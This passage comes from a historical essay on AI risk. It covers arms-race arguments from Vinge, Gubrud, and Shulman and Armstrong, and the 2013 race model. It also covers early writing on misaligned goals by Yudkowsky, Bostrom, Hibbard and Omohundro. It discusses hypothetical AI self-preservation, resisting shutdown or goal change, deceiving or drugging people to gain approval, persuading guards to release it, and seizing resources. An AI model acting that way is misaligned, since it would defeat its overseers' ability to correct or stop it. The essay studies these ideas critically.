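Garvey thinks the project posed no real threat, because it consisted of basic research and included no plans for commercial products. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, also saw a less hostile motive. His *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) described the project as Japan's attempt to stop copying foreign science and produce its own.

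The alarm still prompted new research programmes in the United States and Europe. Thirteen American companies formed a joint research company, Britain started a $500 million programme, and a European programme received $1.5 billion for five years. DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the initiative's goal as a machine that would run ten billion instructions per second to see, hear, speak and think like a person. To win support from Congress and the armed services, DARPA's director tied the research to three military products: a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing battles. The Japanese project was only one reason for the initiative. DARPA's managers also believed the technology was ready, and President Reagan was increasing defence spending. But many members of Congress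 found Japan more alarming than the Soviet Union.

Both programmes ended quietly. In June 1992 the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone who wanted it, including foreigners. The computer industry had moved in another direction during the project's ten years. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged that its economic impact so far was probably close to zero, though he thought this an unfair test of basic research and expected large benefits later. Strategic Computing ended on June 30, 1993, after spending just over $1 billion. It had helped produce much faster computers, but the software had not kept up, and the programme never came close to building a machine that could think.

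The episode is good evidence that fear of a rival can bring in a lot of funding, even when the rival is not really racing. It is much weaker evidence about the dangers of a race, because no machine of the time could have caused a catastrophe, so nobody had to choose between speed and safety. Many of the people who spread the alarm also stood to gain from it. Garvey quotes a participant at a Strategic Computing conference who said "We've got the money" and already counted the programme a success.

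### Why Vinge thought a ban would fail

Three months before Strategic Computing ended, Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which took Good's idea of an intelligence explosion further. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbade the work would only ensure that someone else made the advance first. Since every country can reason this way, none would stop.

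He applied the same reasoning to safety measures. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. This is a stronger claim than the one about bans, because it applies even to builders who would much prefer to be careful.

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, and asked whether the government might try to prevent one. They agreed that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built powerful AI first. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes his account.

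Vinge's argument has some historical support. The same essay cites Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no arms control agreement had ever stopped a technology that the United States both wanted and was able to develop. It also gives counterexamples from the physicist Jürgen Altmann, such as the bans on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. The two kinds of evidence are easy to reconcile, because an army with ordinary weapons loses little power by giving up blinding lasers. Vinge's argument is therefore strongest if AI brings a very large advantage, which is also when a race would be most dangerous.

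Vinge thought that people had some control over what happened. He compared them to someone starting an avalanche, who cannot stop it but may be able to influence where it goes. He admitted that it might be hard to know which way to push.

### Gubrud on why equal rivals would be unstable

Vinge's argument explains why countries would keep developing AI. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, tried to explain why this might lead to war. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) is mainly about molecular nanotechnology, but Gubrud thought advanced AI could lead to most of the same dangers even if nanotechnology proved unworkable.

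Gubrud's paper contains one of the earliest known uses of "artificial general intelligence", several years before Legg suggested the phrase to Goertzel. He used it for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over from people in almost any industrial or military task. Such a system had to be able to do work like running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, but it did not have to be conscious.

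He first argued that during the Cold War, human labour did more than materials or technology to limit how many weapons a country could design and build. People got tired, made mistakes and resisted "being herded into senseless wars". Machines that could do all their work would remove this limit. A fully automated industry could also build more of itself, so production could double repeatedly.

When factories can copy themselves, a country that starts slightly late can fall far behind. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries start with equal industries and that automated factories double in number every six months. A country that begins a year late would have a quarter as many factories as its rival, and one that begins two years late would have a sixteenth as many. With nanotechnology, Gubrud imagined a doubling time of perhaps fifteen minutes, so a delay of one hour would have the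 same effect as two years in the example. He expected ordinary automated factories to copy themselves much more slowly. Either way, each country would have a strong reason to start building before its rival did, even if neither wanted a war. In the nuclear arms race, a country could fall somewhat behind and still destroy its enemy, so there was less reason to panic.

The growing arsenals would also give an advantage to whoever struck first. No borders separate opposing forces in the oceans and in space, so huge numbers of small weapons would be mixed together. An attacker could order all of its weapons to hit the nearest enemy at the same moment. The more crowded the weapons became, the faster the attack would be, leaving less time for a warning, which can travel no faster than light. A country that knew it was slightly weaker might build in secret and then feel that it had to use its head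 start before losing it.

Leaders would also have less time to think. Gubrud worried about "virtual" arsenals, his term for weapons that a country had not yet built but could produce in days. Counting a rival's missiles would then reveal little about its strength. Tiny machines sent to spy might also be capable of sabotage, so a country that found them would struggle to tell whether it was under attack.

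Gubrud's comparison was with the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis. By the time of the crisis, long-range missiles had cut the warning of an attack to minutes. According to him, President Kennedy's top military advisers wanted an immediate assault on Cuba, where the Soviet commander had orders to respond to one with nuclear weapons. The comparison supports his claim that new weapons are most dangerous while they are spreading and still unfamiliar. It also shows that two hostile powers can get through such a period without war, though he thought they had been lucky.

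Gubrud doubted that a government could avoid all this by winning the race, because he thought no lead was likely to last. Developing the technology early is expensive, so a country that could not afford a crash programme might still develop it soon after one that could. The leading country would have "at most a few years" to decide whether to impose a world order that kept rivals from rising, or to face them as equals. He thought elected politicians would probably not dare to attack a large nuclear power that had not provoked them.

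Gubrud made this argument about nanotechnology, and it fits AI less well. If the leader's machines speed up its own research, as Good expected, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Gubrud's case for instability also depends heavily on how quickly production can double. If automated factories still needed steel, fuel and months of construction, rivals would have time to notice and respond, and nuclear weapons would keep deterring both sides in the meantime. Gubrud thought nanotechnology might overcome nuclear deterrence by making shelters and interceptors very cheap, but he didn't explain how AI alone could overcome it.

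### Arms control and shared security

Gubrud focused on weapons, whereas Joy would later ask scientists to give up certain kinds of knowledge. Gubrud accepted that nobody could reliably verify a total ban on using nanotechnology in weapons. But he thought the greatest danger was the quantity of arms that countries might produce, and mass production is hard to hide. Countries could promise not to mass-produce these arms or prepare factories to do so, and let one another monitor compliance on their own territory.

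He proposed several steps that countries could take before the technology arrived: banning weapons in orbit, continuing nuclear disarmament, and agreeing on who owned the resources of the oceans and space before anyone could exploit them. He thought controls would be much easier to set up in peacetime than during an arms race, but the only natural support for arms control is public fear of war, which is weakest in peacetime.

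In the long run he saw no alternative to "an integrated international security system", in effect a single global regime. Countries would keep their own local laws but give up the right to defend themselves independently. He did not explain how states that distrusted one another too much to disarm would come to trust such a system, but he acknowledged that his proposals needed unprecedented cooperation and would probably collapse if countries kept threatening each other.

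AI adds another problem, because inspectors can count factories and missiles but cannot judge a program's capability by looking at the building it runs in. Some strategists reject arms control for AI altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the observation that AI could greatly increase a state's power. Gubrud started from much the same belief but concluded that states could not safely compete for that power.

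### What governments were doing in the mid-2000s

Governments in 2005 wanted useful machines, and no public strategy of any major power seems to have treated AGI as a prize.

The United States had the most specific military targets. In a defence law of October 2000, Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' deep-strike aircraft would be unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. The law used the term "remotely controlled", so a person could still operate them from a distance. The armed forces missed the target for ground vehicles by a wide margin.

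DARPA organised its desert races partly to help reach that target. On March 13, 2004, fifteen vehicles set out on a course of about 142 miles in the Mojave Desert, competing for a $1 million prize. None finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little more than seven miles. In the October 2005 race, 22 of the 23 vehicles that started got farther than that. Stanford's car, Stanley, won $2 million by finishing in just under seven hours, and two Carnegie Mellon vehicles finished within about twenty minutes of its time.

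This was remarkable progress in nineteen months, but the task was narrow. The organisers gave each team a list of coordinates shortly before the start, so the vehicle only had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles. The contest was public, and most of the competitors were universities and companies that wanted others to know how their machines worked.

In February 2006, China's government published a science plan for the years to 2020. It aimed to raise research spending to 2.5% of national output and to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology. This motive was much like the wish to stop relying on imported science that McCarthy had seen in Japan. The plan mentioned intelligent sensing and service robots among many promising technologies, but none of its major national projects was for AI. Those projects included computer chips, large passenger aircraft, new medicines and exploration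 of the Moon.

The idea of runaway machine intelligence occasionally reached officials. A 2007 study of nanotechnology for the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee noted that some observers forecast a Singularity, but treated the forecast as speculation. Secret programmes may have existed, but it is unlikely that any was close to AGI, given how far the best public laboratories were from it.

Gubrud had written that nobody was racing to build nanotechnology because nobody was close, and that a race would probably begin once the goal seemed achievable with about five years of effort. If he was right, governments in 2005 were behaving as expected, so none of this counts much against him. The worry was about what they would do later, and it had become a practical subject by the time Perry World House and RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025),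 a collection of papers mainly about the United States and China.

### A single world power, or a war over the machines

Gubrud's global regime is one example of a singleton, which Bostrom defined in a 2006 article as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. The definition is deliberately broad, covering a democratic world republic, a global dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that has taken charge. It also covers a shared moral code, as long as the code includes effective means of enforcing it.

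A singleton would end arms races because it would have no rivals. It could also delay a dangerous invention until people understood it. Without a singleton, Vinge's argument applies, and any country that waits has to trust all the others to wait too.

The same lack of rivals makes a singleton dangerous. A bad government today may lose a war, lose its most talented people to other countries, or lose support when its citizens see how others live. None of these could happen to a bad singleton. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian rule would therefore be much more likely to last under a world government. Bostrom recognised the problem and compared a singleton to putting all one's eggs in one basket, but he thought that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, for better or worse.

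Countries could create a singleton by agreement before anyone built a superintelligent machine, as Gubrud hoped, or one country might become the singleton by building the machine first. The second possibility makes a race worse, because the winner would gain permanent control of the world. The mutual fear that Maxwell Cade had described in 1966 could lead to either outcome.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who was trying to build "artificial brains" out of electronic circuits, expected the main conflict to be between people with opposing beliefs. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that people would divide over whether to build "artilects", his word for machines with godlike intelligence. "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next step in evolution, while "Terrans" would want to stop them because the machines might wipe people out. De Garis forecast a war late in the century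 that could kill billions.

De Garis argued that the Terrans would have to attack before the machines existed, because afterward it would be too late to resist them. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. He reached his figure of billions of deaths partly by extending the growth in deaths from one major war to the next.

The argument for attacking early is sound if the Terrans are nearly certain both that the machines would kill everyone and that they are about to appear. Few people are that certain about a technology that does not exist yet. The predicted death toll is much harder to defend. It depends on a trend that had not continued since 1945, and a state that wants to stop a project need not start a world war. In 1981, for example, Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor in Iraq with a single air raid. De Garis did notice that some people might fight to prevent anyone, including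 their own government, from winning the race, a possibility Gubrud had largely left out.

### Shulman and Armstrong's comparison with nuclear weapons

By the end of the decade, the worry was getting more systematic study. Carl Shulman, who worked with the Singularity Institute, took up a dispute about regulation in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). Some writers wanted rules to slow AI down so that people had time to make it safe. Others answered that competition between countries would defeat such rules, and pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman asked how far the nuclear comparison held.

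In a 2011 summary of a planned paper, Shulman and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong argued that countries would gain more from an agreement on AI than they had from agreements on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to reach one.

The first difference was what the winner would gain. Shulman and Armstrong did not think drones and other automated weapons would upset the balance between great powers, because a country slightly behind could still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion would matter because it would speed up the development of other technologies. If a country's machines made research twenty times as fast, a lead of six months would equal ten years of ordinary progress. The country might then be able to disarm a nuclear rival safely, which no single new weapon would allow.

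They thought leads of this length were realistic. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The gaps would probably have been longer without help, since the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and British scientists had taken part in it. But software may be easier to steal than a bomb programme, because a thief who copies the finished program may need to build only the computers to run it.

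The second difference was the risk of an accident during development. The scientists who built the atomic bomb had considered whether a test could set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone, but informal calculations showed that this was extremely improbable. There is therefore little historical evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a real risk of that kind. Shulman and Armstrong believed that AI posed such a risk, drawing on arguments about machines that pursue harmful goals, including a chapter Yudkowsky had drafted in 2006.

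An accident of this sort would harm every country, while most of the benefit of winning would go to one. Each country would therefore take more risk than the countries would choose together. Shulman and Armstrong gave examples of how speed could reduce safety. More computing power would let machines think faster or run in more copies, but people could not then supervise them in detail. Machines that had to decide so quickly would need very general rules, which would make their behaviour harder to predict.

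They also pointed out that the countries most optimistic about the risks would be the most likely to take the lead. This is perhaps the most worrying point in the summary, because it does not require anyone to be reckless. If ten governments honestly estimate the danger and their estimates differ, the government with the lowest estimate will tend to push ahead, and its estimate may be the lowest because it has made a mistake.

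The third difference was that an AI agreement would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one. AI research doesn't need the rare materials and large plants that reveal a nuclear programme, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout every country that signed. Other countries can punish one that breaks a nuclear agreement, but a country that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be able to ignore any punishment. AI also brings large benefits long before it becomes dangerous, so a general ban would be unpopular.

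Shulman and Armstrong described one hopeful possibility, in which early AI systems give some countries a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, and those countries use the systems to enforce safety rules and then "go slow" on the next steps. This depends on the early systems being safe, and it amounts to a singleton, or something close to one, because enforcement falls to whoever is ahead.

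### The 2013 model of a race

The mathematical model promised in the summary appeared two years later in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

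A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety s, the team behind has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it.
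- It can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth almost s − Δ.

Cutting safety is better whenever s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can sustain is therefore Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the other team would cut its safety to just under 0.4 and win, because winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to it and accepting defeat is worth only 0.3. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 instead has the same effect.

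Both teams would prefer a safer race, since neither wants a disaster and both know exactly how likely one is. The danger arises only because each team faces the threat that the other will cut its precautions.

### Why more information could make the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They thought the second case was close to the real situation in 2013, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The table shows the chance of disaster according to their formulas if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

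| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Teams that know neither choose an intermediate level of precaution. Not knowing reduces the risk a lot when there are two teams with moderate enmity, but only a little when there are five.

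In every case in the table, more teams and more enmity between them increase the danger. But adding teams can make the race safer in a case the table doesn't cover, where capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. With more teams, a weak team that skimps on precautions is less likely to win.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that groups build trust, share discoveries, merge their projects or agree on common aims. They also suggested that researchers favour approaches to AI in which haste brings little advantage. They thought teams should keep their abilities secret in some situations, but noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

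The last point conflicts with Gubrud's remedy, which required countries to accept inspections. The conflict depends partly on what the inspectors learn. Knowing that a rival is close behind may be dangerous, while knowing that it is still taking precautions is reassuring. The model cannot represent the second kind of knowledge very well, because its teams have no way to make a promise and prove that they are keeping it. It is therefore better as an explanation of why a race without agreements is dangerous than as an argument against transparency.

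### What the model leaves out

Some omissions make the model look too pessimistic. In the model, teams cannot sign a treaty, and no government sets a minimum level of safety. Safety always slows a team down, although in practice a machine that does what its makers want may also be more useful and sell better. Teams also cannot learn from small accidents, because the first failure is a disaster.

Other assumptions make the model look too hopeful. Every team knows how dangerous its own choices are, so no team wins because it underestimates the danger, as Shulman and Armstrong had feared. No team hates a rival enough to prefer a disaster to the rival's success. The losers accept defeat, whereas Gubrud and de Garis expected some of them to attack. Building the AI without a disaster counts as a success whatever its owner does with it, so the model leaves out the possibility that the winner becomes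 a tyrant.

In the model, the most able team always wins when abilities are known, but luck matters a great deal in real research. Luck could change the model's result in either direction, because it would make a leader less confident in its advantage but would also mean that cutting precautions gave a team only a chance of winning.

The numbers are therefore illustrations, and nobody could measure enmity or capability on these scales. The useful part is the mechanism by which a race can lead careful people to take risks they all regret. A longer lead or less hostility reduces those risks.

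The competitors in the model are teams, which could as easily be companies as countries. When Shulman and Armstrong's summary appeared on a website, one reader asked whether a race between companies also deserved attention. In 2013, the Center on Long-Term Risk thought that a race between governments could easily be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate.

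The same essay considered whether people should discuss an AI race in public, since doing so might lead governments to start one sooner. It concluded that the risk was probably small, because films had already made the idea of very powerful AI familiar and governments that thought about the problem decades in advance would have time to negotiate. This may well have been right about the general idea, but Feigenbaum's tour of American universities had shown that a specific warning about a specific country could have a large effect within two years.

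## 2001 to 2008: the fear that an AI would act on its own

Armstrong and colleagues assumed in their model of a race that a carelessly built machine could cause a disaster by itself. Between 2001 and 2008, a few writers warned that a capable machine would pursue whatever goal it had, and that people could die simply because the goal left them out. This danger is less dramatic than the one in films, where such a machine usually rebels because it resents its makers or wants power.

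### Why rebellion was the wrong picture

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) began with stories that imagined AIs as enemies who might revolt, allies who might betray their human partners, or comrades whose affection might not last. Yudkowsky traced all of these to social instincts that evolved in humans. Selfishness and the urge to retaliate helped human ancestors survive. A machine has no such ancestry, so it would not resent serving people unless something in its design made it.

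*Creating Friendly AI*, a near-book-length work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, defined a Friendly AI as one that benefits people and does not harm them once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that relied on the machine being stupid or believing something false, because such a safeguard would fail as the machine improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force.

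Yudkowsky was still fairly hopeful in 2001. He considered a sceptic's story in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it turns the whole solar system into computers to do so, killing everyone. He answered that the story is shocking only because every listener can tell that the AI's action is unfriendly. He thought that if an AI fully understood how people make such judgements, its designers might not need to compromise. By 2006 he had abandoned the book's approach and conceded that it was a legitimate example of what not to do.

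### Bostrom's paperclips

The best-known example of an indifferent machine, a superintelligence that makes paperclips, dates from 2003. Bostrom first used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to show that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its highest goal could be to serve humanity, with no wish to free itself, but it could just as easily have an arbitrary goal, "such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist any attempt to change that goal.

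Later in the paper he explained that this might happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. The machine would then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom did not spell out every step, but the reasoning behind the example is roughly this:

1. The machine values only the number of paperclips, so it never has enough of them.
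2. It plans and invents far better than people do, so it can find ways to make paperclips that nobody foresaw.
3. Farms, cities and human bodies contain material and occupy space that it could use.
4. Sparing them adds nothing to the number of paperclips.
5. People would try to stop it, which gives it a reason to stop them first.

Bostrom imagined a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. He chose a goal with no malice in it, so that the harm had to come from the machine's ability and from what the goal omitted. The open-ended goal is the easiest part of the argument to remove, because programmers could ask for a thousand paperclips instead. But a machine that could never be quite certain of its count might still use more and more resources to check it.

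Bostrom also explained why the machine would not change its goal. Someone who cares about you does not want to become someone who wants to hurt you. Similarly, a machine with one clear highest goal judges every action by that goal, including replacing it. A paperclip machine would predict that a kinder version of itself would make fewer paperclips, so it would not turn itself into one. The same argument made Bostrom optimistic about a machine that starts out friendly, since it would want to stay friendly. He noted that the argument may not apply to humans, who have competing desires and perhaps no highest goal. It may not apply to a machine with similarly competing desires either.

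Keeping the machine on an isolated computer might not help, because it could persuade its handlers to let it out. As preliminary evidence, Bostrom cited an experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI in typed conversations and volunteers acting as guards released him. There were very few conversations, and Yudkowsky kept them secret, so they show only that a person can sometimes persuade a guard to do this.

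Despite all this, Bostrom wanted superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". If it came before advanced nanotechnology, it could protect people from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 10%. The chance of survival is then 70% if superintelligence comes first and 63% if it comes second. But if people use the extra time to make superintelligence safer and cut its risk to 20%, the chance of survival when it comes second rises to 72%, and waiting is better. Bostrom's advice therefore depended on how much safety work people would do while they waited, which he did not estimate.

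### Yudkowsky on imagining AI as human

Yudkowsky (2006) made the most detailed early case for the worry in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited and Oxford University Press published in 2008. Yudkowsky reported finding no existing major works on the subject to cite.

Yudkowsky thought the greatest danger was that people would conclude too early that they understood AI. He reasoned that few people would knowingly press a button that would destroy the world, but many more might press it if they wrongly believed it did something else.

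He blamed much of this misunderstanding on the habit of predicting other minds by imagining oneself in their place, which works well when those minds are human. The habit persists even when people know better. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, people who firmly believed that God could be in many places at once retold stories about God as if he were in one place and did one thing at a time. Other participants made the same mistake, to a lesser degree, about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp.

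Yudkowsky thought people were wrong to assume that a machine will eventually adopt human values because it is clever enough to do so. He compared this mistake to pulp science fiction magazine covers that showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why an insect would find her attractive. If challenged, the artist might answer that sufficiently advanced insects could redesign themselves to prefer soft skin. Yudkowsky replied that they could, but that an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

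He was equally critical of careless pessimism. He used the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a machine will do something because it could, without asking about its motives. A superintelligence could presumably bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. "A powerful AI could wipe us out, so we should not build one" commits the fallacy, and so does "A powerful AI could cure our diseases, so we should build one".

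People can predict the outcome a capable machine will reach even when they can't predict its individual steps. A visitor whose friend drives him to the airport may not know any of the turns in advance, but he can be confident of where they will arrive. Similarly, someone who plays a much stronger chess opponent can't predict the moves but can predict the result. If a machine is cleverer than its makers, they can't approve each of its steps beforehand, so their safety depends on having given it the right goal.

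### Two ways of getting the goal wrong

Yudkowsky divided failures to build a Friendly AI into two loose categories. In a philosophical failure, the makers try to build the wrong thing, which would help nobody even if it worked. In a technical failure, the machine does not work the way its makers think it does.

His example of philosophical failure was a programmer who builds an AI to impose communism, or any other political system the programmer favours. He argued that the early communists were mostly idealists who expected workers to become happier and richer, and that they were wrong about the facts. An AI built to impose communism, rather than to make workers better off, could never correct that mistake, however much it learned. He had made a similar point in 2001 with an imaginary planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so it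 makes sense to tell the AI to reduce accidents and let it find out which side is safer.

Technical failure is harder to notice. Yudkowsky told a story about US Army researchers who wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to detect camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, and trained the network on half of each. It classified the rest perfectly, but when the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

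Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal, but it illustrates a real problem. Both rules, "tank" and "cloudy", fit all 200 photographs, so neither training nor testing on them could reveal which rule the network had learned. The mistake appears only when circumstances change, and they would change greatly if a machine went from being less capable than its makers to far more capable. A goal could look right throughout development and fail afterwards, when the machine might be able to resist correction.

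### The dispute with Hibbard

Yudkowsky cited a 2001 article by Hibbard as an example of technical failure. Hibbard proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Builders would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more capable machines as their basic values. A machine would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were unhappy, so that its innate emotion would be love for all humans.

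Yudkowsky asked whether such a recogniser might also accept a tiny picture of a smiling face. If it did, a superintelligence built to maximise "happiness" might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The system would seem to work well during development, because it could then earn its reward only by pleasing people.

Hibbard saw a draft in June 2006 and objected by email. He made three main points:

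- He had never said that the machine should use the kind of neural network that failed with the tanks.
- By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser better than any human, and tiny pictures would not fool it.
- He had since improved his design. In a 2004 version, the machine kept learning what human happiness was, and the agreement of people guided that learning.

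In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a person.

Yudkowsky answered the email the next day. He argued that the weakness affected this kind of learning in general, so even a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks. He thought the result looked stupid only when compared with what the programmers had intended. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 design. Once the machine was superintelligent, an enormous number of smiling pictures would outweigh people's "frantic frowns".

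### Does Hibbard's answer succeed?

The charge of contradiction fails, because knowing what people mean is different from being motivated by it. A machine could understand that a picture is not a happy person, and that its makers would be horrified by a galaxy full of pictures. If its goal is a high score from the recogniser, this knowledge only helps it predict how people will object. Similarly, humans know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway.

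Hibbard's point about accuracy is better. He claimed that the recogniser, which defines the goal, would itself be very accurate. If it gave a high score only to happy people, the machine's goal would be close to what he intended.

The difficulty is how good it would have to be. Suppose that a machine has 1,000 units of energy and adds up the scores of everything it makes. It takes one unit to make a person happy, and the recogniser gives a happy person 0.99 out of 1. A tiny picture takes a millionth of a unit, and the recogniser, which has never met one, is doubtful and gives it 0.01. The machine's choices are:

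| How it spends the energy | Number | Score for each | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making people happy | 1,000 | 0.99 | 990 |
| Making tiny pictures | 1,000,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000,000 |

The pictures score higher by a factor of about ten thousand, even though the recogniser gives them a very low probability of being happy people. A test on ordinary photographs might never reveal the recogniser's mistakes, but the machine will tend to find them because it searches everything it could make for whatever scores best.

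Continued learning, as in Hibbard's 2004 design, would help with this. If a machine began to make pictures, people could tell it that these did not count, and the recogniser would improve. But this works only while people can still object and the machine cannot easily control what they say. If their agreement guides the learning, a sufficiently capable machine might be able to get it more easily by deceiving or drugging people than by making them happy.

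Bostrom had suggested a more promising way to use the machine's intelligence in 2003. People could ask a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind their request, so that a badly worded goal would do less harm. The machine's understanding of people would then be part of its goal and not just a tool for reaching it. Yudkowsky accepted that this might be possible but thought it was a hard technical problem in its own right. Programmers have long joked about an instruction called "Do What I Mean", which no computer obeys automatically. A careless version might define success as the programmer's satisfaction with the program, which a superintelligence could achieve by rewriting the programmer's brain.

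Yudkowsky therefore won the argument about motivation. His smiley-face example showed that a plausible goal could fail badly, but he sometimes implied that it proved every learned goal would.

### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist in California, argued that a harmless goal would not make a machine harmless. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he predicted that machines able to improve themselves would tend towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. He developed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

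One of his examples was a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. Nobody has given it a desire to survive or to own anything. Yet if it can reason about its own future, it has grounds for several kinds of behaviour:

- **Protecting itself.** A robot that someone has switched off wins no games.
- **Acquiring resources.** More computers would let it examine more moves, and money would buy more computers.
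- **Guarding its goal.** If someone reprograms it to play draughts, it will play less chess, which is bad by its present standard.
- **Improving itself.** A better program would win more games.

Omohundro took the underlying theory from economics. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, had helped to show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it gives each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A machine with inconsistent preferences, such as one that would pay to exchange A for B, B for C, and C for A, could keep trading in circles until it had no money left. Omohundro therefore expected machines that examined themselves to remove such inconsistencies and come to resemble the economist's ideal agent.

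Simple arithmetic is then enough to make the case for self-protection. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more chess games if it keeps running, and there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off tomorrow. That risk lowers its expected wins by 100, so it should prevent the shutdown if doing so means giving up only five wins. The same reasoning applies if the robot's goal is to make paperclips or cure sick people.

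This argument fills the gap Yudkowsky had identified in careless pessimism, because it gives machines with very different goals a common motive for actions that could harm people. But it depends on several assumptions. The machine must care about future results, and not just follow a procedure or answer one question at a time. It must understand that people can switch it off and have some way of preventing them. Preventing them must help its goal more than it hinders it, and nothing else in the goal may outweigh that benefit. A robot that valued its owner's right to switch it off more than it valued 100 games of chess would leave the switch alone.

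There are exceptions even among machines that meet most of these conditions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* notes that if two AIs have the same goal, the weaker one might destroy itself to leave more resources for the stronger. An AI's goal might also be to use as few resources as possible. Omohundro discussed machines that would want to change their goals. One reason might be to make a threat believable, since rivals have more to fear from an opponent who truly wants revenge.

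Wanting resources does not always lead to conflict either. People and companies want them too, but mostly buy them because stealing is risky. A chess robot no more powerful than a company would have the same reason to trade. Omohundro's argument becomes frightening when a machine is so much more capable than everyone else that taking resources is easier than buying them. Yudkowsky had described that situation in 2006, when he wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

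### When a machine corrupts its own reward

Both Hibbard's design and Omohundro's theory raise the possibility of wireheading, the second reading of "self-misuse".

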